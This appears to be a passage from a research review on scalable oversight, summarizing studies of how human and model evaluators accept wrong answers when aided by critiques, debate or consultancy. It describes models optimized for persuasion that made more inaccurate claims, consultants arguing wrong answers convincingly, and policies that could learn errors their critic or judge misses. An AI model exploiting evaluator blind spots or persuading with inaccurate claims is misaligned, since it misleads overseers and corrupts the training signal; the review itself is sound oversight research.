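MMLU is a multiple-choice test with known answers. The win rate more than doubled while accuracy on this test fell slightly, so approval can rise a lot without any general gain in knowledge. However, GPT-4o judged the wins in place of people, and MMLU's questions differ from those on the site. The model may have become better at the kind of request visitors make.

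Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They show that companies selected models by users' votes, and they think it likely that some also trained on the data. The study doesn't show that voters preferred wrong answers, because the votes come with no record of which answers were correct.

### Training for persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied models that were openly trying to change people's minds. In three experiments with almost 77,000 UK adults, most participants discussed a political issue with a model, and the researchers measured how far opinions moved compared with a control group. A language model with web search then rated the accuracy of about 467,000 claims from the conversations. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional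 fact-checkers, so they are reasonable but imperfect labels.

In one experiment, a reward model chose each reply from at least 12 candidates, picking the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. With two open Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the models to imitate successful conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not significantly increase persuasion.

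Unlike optimization pressure, model size increased both persuasiveness and accuracy among models with the same conversational training. Further training by developers could outweigh the gain in accuracy. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

Making more claims seems to have persuaded people more than making false ones did. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In the most persuasive setups, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9. The experiments measured opinions on political issues, not belief in particular claims, so we can't calculate a false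 acceptance rate from them.

The trade-off may not be permanent. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a newer chatbot that made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and 95.7% of those claims passed the paper's accuracy threshold. This result covers one model at one point in time, and doesn't show how optimizing that model for persuasion would affect its accuracy. Hackenburg's group has since reported, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), that AI is more persuasive than expert humans. That makes accuracy more important, but doesn't by itself mean that people are accepting more errors.

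### Review of AI-written code

Programmers increasingly review *pull requests* (proposed changes to a shared codebase) written by AI agents. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. About 65% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If doubts remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

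These answers describe what reviewers believe they do. Rahman and colleagues summarize an experiment by a different Singh and colleagues that tested what developers actually accept. In it, 385 developers accepted or rejected a revision to some code. The complexity of the code varied, as did whether a label attributed it to a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, so the caution that reviewers report may not protect them in practice. Greater complexity led developers to accept more incorrect revisions.

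The researchers knew which revisions were correct, so the experiment directly measures acceptance of wrong answers. It also supports complexity as one explanation for why evaluators accepted faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' study. But the experimenters varied the complexity themselves, so the result doesn't show that training for approval produces complex code.

Software repositories provide evidence from ordinary work because a faulty change may need repair after someone has accepted it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) searches for later fixes to agents' merged pull requests and confirms them with human checks and an AI judge. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) runs an automated code checker before and after 1,210 merged fixes by agents to find new problems. Later repairs don't identify every faulty change because some bugs stay hidden, and the code checker flags poor style as well as bugs.

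Both designs start from changes that a project has already accepted, so they can help estimate how many accepted changes were faulty. Calculating a false acceptance rate also requires knowing how many faulty changes reviewers rejected. Acceptance also doesn't always reflect human judgment, since Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that many agent-written pull requests receive no human review.

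## Trials of AI assistance on a fixed set of errors

The simplest way to test AI assistance is to keep the errors fixed and change only what the evaluator sees. This can measure m, the share of otherwise accepted errors that evaluators still accept with assistance, and h, the share of errors that they accept because of the assistance. It can't show how m and h change under training, because none of these trials trained a policy against the assisted evaluators. Another limitation is that many of the trials count the faults people find rather than the answers they accept.

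### Critiques of summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary, with no time limit. Some of these people also saw eight critiques written by a model and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries were written by the same model, by people doing the task honestly, and by people who had planted a flaw that was hard to detect.

Labelers with critiques found about 50% more faults. They criticized 78% of the model's summaries instead of 54%, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. But people who see eight critiques may accept some invalid ones. The misleading summaries are a better test because their writers knew what was wrong with them. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the faults listed by assisted labelers valid, compared with 73%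 for unassisted labelers, so the longer lists were almost as reliable.

Even with help, labelers missed 55% of the planted flaws. Most of the additional faults they found across the trial were minor, although they also found more serious ones.

Labelers found no fault with over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15% of the worst models'. Larger models' critiques improved enough to match the growing difficulty of finding faults, but Saunders and colleagues did not know whether this would hold if both the answers and the critiques were trained with reinforcement learning.

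### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested critiques of code. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, mostly on bugs that contractors had inserted into ChatGPT's programs. The contractors recorded an explanation of each bug. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

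Other contractors reviewed the programs without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. The researchers attribute this mainly to people making fewer comments, then to their limited knowledge of particular programming libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. The evaluators in the RLHF experiment with human judges had only ten minutes per program, but this result suggests that more time alone would not have made them reliable.

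In the human-model teams, a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. The teams covered serious problems more completely than contractors working alone, but no more completely than CriticGPT alone. The contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments, so the teams reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT, though still more than contractors working alone.

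### Invented faults

A critic can find more real bugs by making more claims, but it then also invents more. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance with a search that generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model score + bonus × number of highlighted passages

A larger bonus favors longer critiques, which find more problems but also include more false or trivial ones. Human-model teams achieved a better balance than CriticGPT alone could at any setting. The researchers don't know which balance would produce the best training data, because finding out would require a separate round of RLHF for each balance.

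An invented fault may lead the evaluator to reject a correct answer, and training then discourages correct answers. If the answer is wrong, the evaluator may reject it because of the invented fault rather than the actual error. The reward is then right, but the policy might learn to avoid whatever prompted the false complaint and keep the actual error.

### Rechecking "flawless" answers

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

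The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so the two figures don't show that critiques quadruple the number of errors found. If the critic flagged half of all the "flawless" answers, reviewers would have found serious problems in 12% of the total. If it flagged a quarter, they would have found them in 6%, the same as without critiques. The critic may therefore be useful for choosing which answers to recheck, but the comparison doesn't prove that it helps reviewers find more errors. There were also no gold labels to check against, so some reviewers may have agreed with a mistaken critique.

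McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on ratings made with critiques produces a better policy. They considered the experiment too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would help. They also said it might not, because critics can remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, which a policy could learn to exploit.

### When critiques find more but don't improve decisions

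In another experiment, contractors compared two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to choose the correct one and couldn't run the code. Critiques did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers had sampled many solutions to difficult problems to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but the critic had only one attempt at each solution. The researchers suspect that this difference in computing effort explains the result, but they did not test whether more attempts would help the critic. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure.

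*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a similar problem in a controlled experiment with 29 developers. Some reviewed code from scratch, while others started from a review written by ChatGPT. The second group kept 89% of ChatGPT's comments and reported more minor issues than the first group, but did not find a greater number of serious ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which summarizes this research, adds that the AI reviews redirected developers' attention without saving time or increasing their confidence.

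### Over-reliance

*Over-reliance* means trusting assistance when it is wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who receives an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would remove the benefit of having a person involved.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having raters check facts in sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. It was correct on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. The main trial focused on 280 sentences where the assistant had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. It compared ten conditions, with about 72 raters in each, that varied which parts of the assistant's output raters saw.

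| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI verdict was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Only the version with search results and quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the assistant was right, but misled them when it was wrong. The assistant was right on about 60% of the sentences, so a gain of 15 percentage points on those would offset a loss of about 22 points on the others.

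This balance would get worse if a policy were trained against evaluators who used the same assistant, because raters would more often see a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation. Showing raters evidence without a verdict may be safer, but the trial didn't test it under such training. The results also combine false acceptances with rejections of accurate sentences, so they don't show how much each contributed to the effect.

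The benefit of assistance also depended on the raters' skill. In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy over the whole set rose to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, search results and quotations no longer helped significantly. Showing everything, including the verdict and the assistant's confidence, made raters less accurate than they were alone. A form of assistance that passes an initial trial may therefore need retesting even if the policy and the assistant stay the same.

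Another approach is to let the AI judge the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. With majority votes from raters who saw search results and quotations, this approach was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no assistance. It requires an AI whose confidence reflects its accuracy. If a policy learned to produce errors that the AI confidently accepted, no person would see them.

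People may also notice that an AI is wrong without changing their decision. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with help from an AI judge whose output contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right, so recognizing an error had little effect on how often they revised a rating. A trial that counts only the errors people notice could overstate how much AI assistance improves the labels used for training.

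### One adviser or two

Debate addresses over-reliance by giving the judge an opposing argument. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy on 121 claims about COVID-19. Of the 68 human judges, half held mainstream views about the disease and half held skeptical ones. The judges decided whether a claim was true, questioned either one AI consultant or two AI debaters for three rounds, and then decided again.

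Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but fell slightly from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The change in consultancy's overall accuracy hides a large effect, because the consultant argued for the wrong side in about half the sessions. Their detailed results make it possible to calculate how often judges agreed with the consultant:

| Position the consultant defended | Sessions | Judges who agreed before | Judges who agreed after |
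|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 39% | 63% |

The consultant increased agreement by 22 points when it was right and 23 points when it was wrong. With debate, the share of judges who chose the wrong side fell from 37% to 30%.

The difference between the protocols was clearest among judges with mainstream views. Consultancy reduced their accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0%, while debate raised it from 64.2% to 71.1%. Skeptical judges improved under both protocols, with no statistically significant difference between the two. Both protocols left judges overconfident, but their confidence tracked their accuracy better after debate.

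*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, produced the arguments. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person judged only one case, so experience with earlier debates couldn't affect the result. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but stayed at about 50% after consultancy.

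This supports the earlier finding, but the judges chose between two statements and began below the 50% expected from guessing. More than half of the 16-point gain would therefore have occurred if debate had merely made them guess at random. The percentages suggest about 90 judges, which would make the standard error of their final accuracy about 5 points. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit transferred to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant.

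In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking trial, by contrast, debate neither helped when the assistant's verdict was right nor hurt when it was wrong. Raters saw two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts but couldn't question the debaters. The reports were twice as long as any other form of assistance, so some raters may have ignored them, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides. Raters could also search the web, so they had less need for the reports. Together, these trials suggest that debate is a better safeguard than a single persuasive adviser, but they don't show that it reliably improves on every form of help. Other experiments test whether debate keeps its advantage as the debaters become more persuasive.

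### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is too hard to judge, another critique could point out its faults. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether each additional level of critique makes the evaluator's job easier. They recruited 32 graduates, most of them experienced data annotators.

In the first experiments, people wrote everything. One person answered a question, another compared two answers, and a third compared two critiques of those answers. On high-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 82.5% and then 90.6%. But later participants could draw on several people's work. Compared with a majority vote among ordinary critiques that took similar effort, critiques of critiques had an advantage of only 0 to 4 percentage points across five tasks, or fewer than three of the 64 questions in each task.

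The researchers then replaced the human answers and critiques with output from two Qwen models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 72 billion. The table gives the accuracy of the people who made the final decision.

| Test and AI model | No AI output | Two AI answers | Answers and critiques | Answers, critiques and critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
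| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from seeing the AI's answers. Adding critiques changed accuracy by between −3 and +8 points, and adding critiques of critiques lowered it in three of the four cases. These results give little support to the idea that adding levels of critique steadily makes oversight easier.

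The choice of questions also favored the method. The researchers removed questions that a model always answered correctly or always answered wrongly, and comparing answers is least useful when every sampled answer is wrong. In their separate tests of AI critics, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave the right answer after comparing two answers 55.5% of the time when one of them was correct, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. A policy that reliably makes the same convincing error would leave an evaluator with only wrong answers to compare.

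### Why the source of the errors matters

A critic's success rate depends on how researchers obtained the errors. *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of test sets by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), contains errors obtained in a variety of ways. It covers medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, and includes expert notes on the errors in the flawed answers. It tests critics on their own rather than people using them.

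According to the extended 2025 version of *FindTheFlaws*, experts rewrote flawed solutions to many science questions so that the solutions could fool a non-expert with internet access. For the programming set, GPT-4 inserted bugs, and the researchers kept those that tests confirmed but GPT-4 failed to notice. The medical errors arose naturally, but the researchers chose questions that GPT-4 usually got wrong.

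On the medical set, the best model correctly described the error in 80% of flawed answers, compared with 34% for an individual clinician. This is encouraging for AI assistance, but the researchers excluded 97 of the original 319 questions from their analysis because neither of the two clinicians who reviewed each one agreed with the official answer. Convincing errors may be hardest to correct on questions where experts disagree, but this kind of test can't include those questions without a trustworthy answer to grade against.

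The collection also tests detecting an error separately from explaining it. In one programming test, models examined arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for faulty reasons. The best model identified the problem 40% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 26%. A critic that is good at detecting wrong answers may therefore still give an evaluator a misleading explanation.

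The source of an error affects which cases enter a trial and which are missing:

| Source of error | How researchers know the answer is wrong | Likely bias in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted by a person or model | Whoever inserted it recorded the change | Too many local faults that are easy to describe |
| Natural and already caught by a reviewer | The reviewer explained the problem | Too few errors that people miss |
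| Natural and found by tests or experts | The answer failed a test or experts rejected it | Too few errors that tests miss or experts dispute |
| Assigned to a consultant or debater | Researchers chose which side would be wrong | May not resemble errors the model would make by itself |
| Produced by optimization against evaluators | Researchers need separate gold labels | Too few errors that those evaluators can catch |

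McAleese and colleagues' work shows that results can differ between inserted and natural errors. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but 63% of the time on natural bugs that a person had already caught. The natural bugs were easier for people to find and less severe. Without the search procedure, CriticGPT was better than ChatGPT at catching inserted bugs but could be less thorough on natural ones, partly because it had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

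Optimization further changes the mixture of errors, which can change the share a critic exposes even if the critic stays the same. Suppose a critic exposes 80% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. If 90% of a policy's errors are obvious, the critic exposes 74% of them overall. If training removes most of the obvious errors, so that they make up only 30% of those left, the critic exposes 38%. A trial on the first set would therefore poorly predict the critic's performance on the second. Recchia and colleagues likewise warn that the errors in their study may differ from those of deceptive models or models trained in debate.

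The difference can also favor the critic. A policy trained only against unaided people might learn to invent quotations, which a critic with access to the source can easily expose. When contractors choose bugs to insert because a critic sometimes missed them, those bugs could be harder for that critic to catch than the errors of a policy trained without it. As in the earlier worked example, this advantage disappears once the critic takes part in training.

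## Experiments that raise the strength or persuasiveness of the model being judged

Trials on a fixed set of errors can't show what happens as the model making the errors improves. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues varied how persuasive the models were. They found that judges became less accurate as lone consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

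### Hidden stories and verified quotations

The questions came from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues later used. The models could read the story each question was about, but the judge couldn't. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Debate and consultancy both ran for three rounds, and consultants defended the wrong answer half the time. Models could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

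The researchers made models more persuasive mainly through best-of-N sampling, in which GPT-4-Turbo, which hadn't seen the story either, picked the most persuasive of N arguments. They combined four language models with several values of N and a method for revising arguments after criticism to create 20 debaters, which they ranked in a tournament.

The ranking used Elo ratings, a system developed for chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

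1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Two debaters with equal ratings are equally likely to win, and a debater with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of the time. A rating depends only on how often a debater persuades the judge, so it can be calculated without gold labels.

The researchers also rated how persuasive each debater was when defending correct answers and, separately, when defending wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. When copies of the same model debated each other on new questions, judges were more accurate if the model had a higher rating. The pattern held for three different judge models.

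Access to checkable evidence probably explains much of this. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations and invented fewer. In a separate test, judges did better when debaters could only quote the story than when they could also argue, so adding free argument helped the debater defending the wrong answer. Judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote, so quotations helped the debater defending the right answer. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can show the judge verified evidence, because otherwise a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

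With a lone consultant, best-of-N sampling made arguments for wrong answers more persuasive relative to arguments for correct ones. The researchers suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones, so selection has more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers. Taking the majority of several verdicts from the same judge model raised accuracy by 4 percentage points in debate but slightly lowered it in consultancy. Voting mostly removes random mistakes, so the mistakes in consultancy seem systematic.

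In the decomposition's notation, consultancy roughly shows u rising, while debate shows the aided rate a falling. But each debater's opponent was a copy of the same model under the same selection, so both improved together. The result doesn't show what happens when a policy improves and its critic stays the same. If, for example, defending the correct answer were worth 100 Elo points, the correct answer would win 64% of the time between equal debaters, but only 36% of the time if the debater defending the wrong answer were 200 points stronger.

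The debaters also varied in policy strength and optimization pressure at the same time. The underlying language model affected persuasiveness more than any other factor, and the gains from best-of-N leveled off at about 16 samples for GPT-4-Turbo. The two trends still ran in opposite directions when the researchers looked only at Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo with different values of N.

### People saw only one level of persuasiveness

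The same study tested human judges. The researchers recruited 30 people and kept 21 after a training and test phase, selecting them by how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. Those 21 gave 953 verdicts in the main test.

| Judge's accuracy | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human judges saw only one level of persuasiveness, that of GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling. Their results show that debate worked better than consultancy at that level. The trends in accuracy as persuasiveness rises come entirely from model judges.

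In debate, judges were 88% accurate, so the wrong answer won 12% of the time. In consultancy, the overall error rate was 22%, but that averages over consultants who argued for the correct answer and those who argued for the wrong one, so the false acceptance rate could be much higher. If people had accepted every correct answer, they would have accepted 44% of the wrong ones. People struggled mainly with consultants who argued for the wrong answer.

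The trends may not hold for people. The human judges were underconfident in debate, while the model judges were overconfident. Model judges also favored longer arguments and were more affected by which answer came first, although the experiment limited transcript length and swapped the answer order to reduce these effects.

In later experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate helped human judges but had mixed effects on weaker models judging similar debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. These models started far above the human judges' 41.3%, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall.

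A small independent rerun supports the basic advantage of debate. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran the original code on 40 questions with GPT-4 Turbo in every role and no selection for persuasiveness. The judge was right 40% of the time alone and 82.5% with debate. In consultancy, it accepted 39 of 40 correct answers but also 27 of 40 wrong ones, for an average accuracy of 65%, although the published table gives 57.5%. Because the rerun used only one level of persuasiveness, it doesn't test how accuracy changes as persuasiveness rises.

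### Judges who can see the evidence

When the story is hidden from the judge, debaters can help simply by passing on information the judge lacks. In many real evaluations, the evaluator can see everything relevant but can't reason through it well enough. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were four language models of equal or lower strength.

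Judges answering questions about a text they couldn't see did better with debate than with consultancy or no help, except for the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. Every judge did even better when it could read the text.

On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate also beat consultancy, but it compared much less well with the judge answering alone. With debate, GPT-3.5 did better, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse, but it was the same model as the debaters, so it wasn't a weaker judge overseeing a stronger model. Kenton and colleagues conclude from the two mid-strength judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, that debate offers little or no benefit when a weaker model judges a stronger one on such questions.

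The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was also weaker. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments raised the debater's Elo rating but didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Across five debaters of different strengths, the judge's accuracy rose with the debater's rating on the hidden-text questions. The other questions showed no clear trend, but the debaters' ratings on them were closer together, which would make a trend harder to detect. The researchers still considered the overall pattern weakly promising, because stronger debaters tended to make the judge slightly more accurate.

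Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024), in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*, got much the same result on 100 grade-school mathematics questions. They generated a wrong answer and a supporting proof for each question, then tested seven debaters with four judges. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and didn't consistently beat the unaided judge. More persuasive debaters didn't make judges more accurate. The Elo ratings used to measure persuasiveness also seemed to partly reflect the judge's taste, since GPT-3.5 as a judge sided most often with itself as a debater. A rise in rating may therefore have little to do with how convincing the argument would be to a person.

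All these experiments used prompted models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate when the debaters were trained, so the value of debate may depend on that training.

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to run a similar test with people. Participants who couldn't program judged claims about a program's output, with models arguing for the right or wrong answer. The researchers stopped after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued too poorly for wrong answers to easy questions. Any form of oversight looks safer when tested on such models than it would be with a model that had learned to defend its errors.

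### Wrong answers that the model chose itself

A model assigned the wrong answer also makes different errors from the ones it would make by itself. To study this, Kenton and colleagues looked at cases where the consultant, or one of the two debaters, defended the answer it would have chosen. The model chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

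When the model chose the wrong answer, judges accepted it much less often if a second model argued against it. They also rejected more of the model's correct answers. On the text and image questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with or without the opponent, while weaker judges were less accurate with one. Whether debate is the better training signal therefore depends on how much worse it is to reward an error than to reject a correct answer.

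Lone consultants also misled judges more often with wrong answers they had chosen than with wrong answers the researchers had assigned, probably because a strong model makes its own mistakes on harder questions, where the judge is also more likely to be wrong. Experiments that assign the wrong answer at random may therefore underestimate how often evaluators accept a policy's real errors.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

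*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also studied answers that models produced freely. A stronger model solved a problem, and a second copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. Both then made two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same company judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, only the model that wrote the solution defended it.

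The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. The gold labels came from full tests or exact solutions, and the judge could see the whole problem. The table shows the accepted-error share.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | All wrong answers | Accepted: answer only | Accepted: consultancy | Accepted: one critique | Accepted: full debate |
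|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 26% | 17.0% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 38% | 13.3% | 18.3% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 40% | 16.0% | 27.7% | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 32% | 13.0% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 35% | 11.3% | 13.3% | 11.1% | 14.9% |

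Compared with consultancy, debate reduced accepted errors by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in three pairs and gave no benefit in the other two. The paper calls this a fall in the false positive rate, but the figures are shares of all answers. The share of wrong answers that were accepted fell by more, from about 61% to 33% for the larger Qwen pair and from about 70% to 47% for the Opus pair. This calculation would be less reliable for the Gemini pair because its consultancy run used some different answers.

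The result for Opus depends on the baseline. When the judge saw only the answer, with nobody defending or criticizing it, it accepted about 41% of the wrong answers, slightly fewer than with debate. But it also rejected many more correct ones. Correct answers that it rejected made up 21.0% of all answers without help and 0.8% with debate. Debate therefore roughly halved the overall error rate, from 37% to 19%.

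Most of the benefit came from a single critique. In the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening assessment agreed 94–99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate. Adding a second consultant didn't close the gap to debate on the programming tasks, so more text alone was not enough.

### Whether the judge checks the critic or follows it

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help:

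- The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones.
- The judge must check the critic's claims, for example by running through a proposed counterexample, and not merely summarize them.

They measured the first condition with *macro-F1*. An F1 score combines the share of answers given a label that should have it with the share of answers that should have the label and receive it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". A judge that accepts everything when 74% of answers are correct has 74% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

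In the three pairs that benefited, the critic scored higher than the unaided judge, and the judge scored within 3 points of the critic when it had the critic's help. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. Every model could check answers better than it could produce them, so that ability alone wasn't enough for a pair to benefit.

For the second condition, Claude Opus read the judges' reasoning and recorded whether they had done their own checking. Among correct verdicts, judges in the successful pairs had checked 78–100% of the time. In the gpt-oss pair, the rate was 67–82% without a critic and 16–31% with one. It also fell in the smaller Qwen pair. These judges seem to have treated the critic's opinion as a reason to stop checking, which resembles over-reliance in people. Nobody compared Opus's labels with human readings, but the differences are large.

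Neither condition was met in either unsuccessful pair, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The three pairs that gained were also the most capable, so general capability could explain part of the pattern. Two of those three also worked on a different task from the unsuccessful pairs. With only five pairs, the conditions are a useful hypothesis about when critiques help, which developers could test on a small labeled sample before relying on a critic.

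*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the researchers' updated account, weakens the claim about checking. It reports that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics are more likely to be wrong on hard questions, so some of this drop would occur anyway. But the researchers conclude that judges are probably "rubber stamping" the critic's view much of the time. A judge can show some checking in its reasoning and still usually agree with the critic.

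If judges mostly follow the critic, the errors it misses limit how much assistance can help. The larger Qwen critic endorsed about 27% of the wrong answers, and the Opus critic about 51%. Each critic was the same model that had written the answers. If a policy learned to produce more of the errors its critic endorses, a judge who mostly follows that critic would rarely catch them.

The update also adds mathematics problems, for a total of eight combinations of models and tasks. Debate improved on consultancy in five of them, including the gpt-oss pair on mathematics, although that pair showed no benefit on code. The pair's macro-F1 on mathematics was 0.746 with debate and 0.750 when the judge saw only the answer, so debate avoided the harm that consultancy did but was no better than showing the judge no argument.

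A commenter objected that macro-F1 could make debate look better just because its judges accept and reject answers in more balanced proportions. The researchers responded by reporting ordinary accuracy, which was 7.6 to 10.9 points higher for debate than for consultancy in the original three successful pairs. So the gain doesn't come from using macro-F1, though macro-F1 may exaggerate its size.

The gain also depends on the judge's strength and instructions. Elasky and colleagues replaced the larger Qwen pair's judge with the same 122B model that had written and criticized the programs. Debate's gain in macro-F1 over consultancy shrank from 0.140 to 0.033, because the stronger judge did much better without a critic while debate scores hardly changed. Giving the original judge simpler instructions also cut the gain, to 0.073.

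This suggests that if human judges stay the same while models improve, a good critic should help them more over time. But the judges would also have to understand the critic's objections and notice when it was wrong. The experiments used no human judges, so they can't show how long people could do this.

### Stronger selection against a judge with a critic

The same group's earlier experiments were much less favorable to debate. *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, 2026) found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. In the most extreme programming case, two GPT-5-mini models each proposed an answer, and a GPT-5-nano judge could accept both, one or neither. The judge accepted 30% of wrong answers when it saw no arguments, 39% with consultancy and 90% with debate.

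Elasky and Nakasako blamed judges that were too willing to believe a confident debater. The later paper blames faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the programming problems. A review flagged at least one such issue in 646 of the 1,140 original problems. If a program follows its instructions but fails a faulty test, a judge who accepts it is scored as wrong. The 90% figure is therefore poor evidence of how often debate makes people or models accept real errors, but it shows how much these measurements depend on reliable gold labels.

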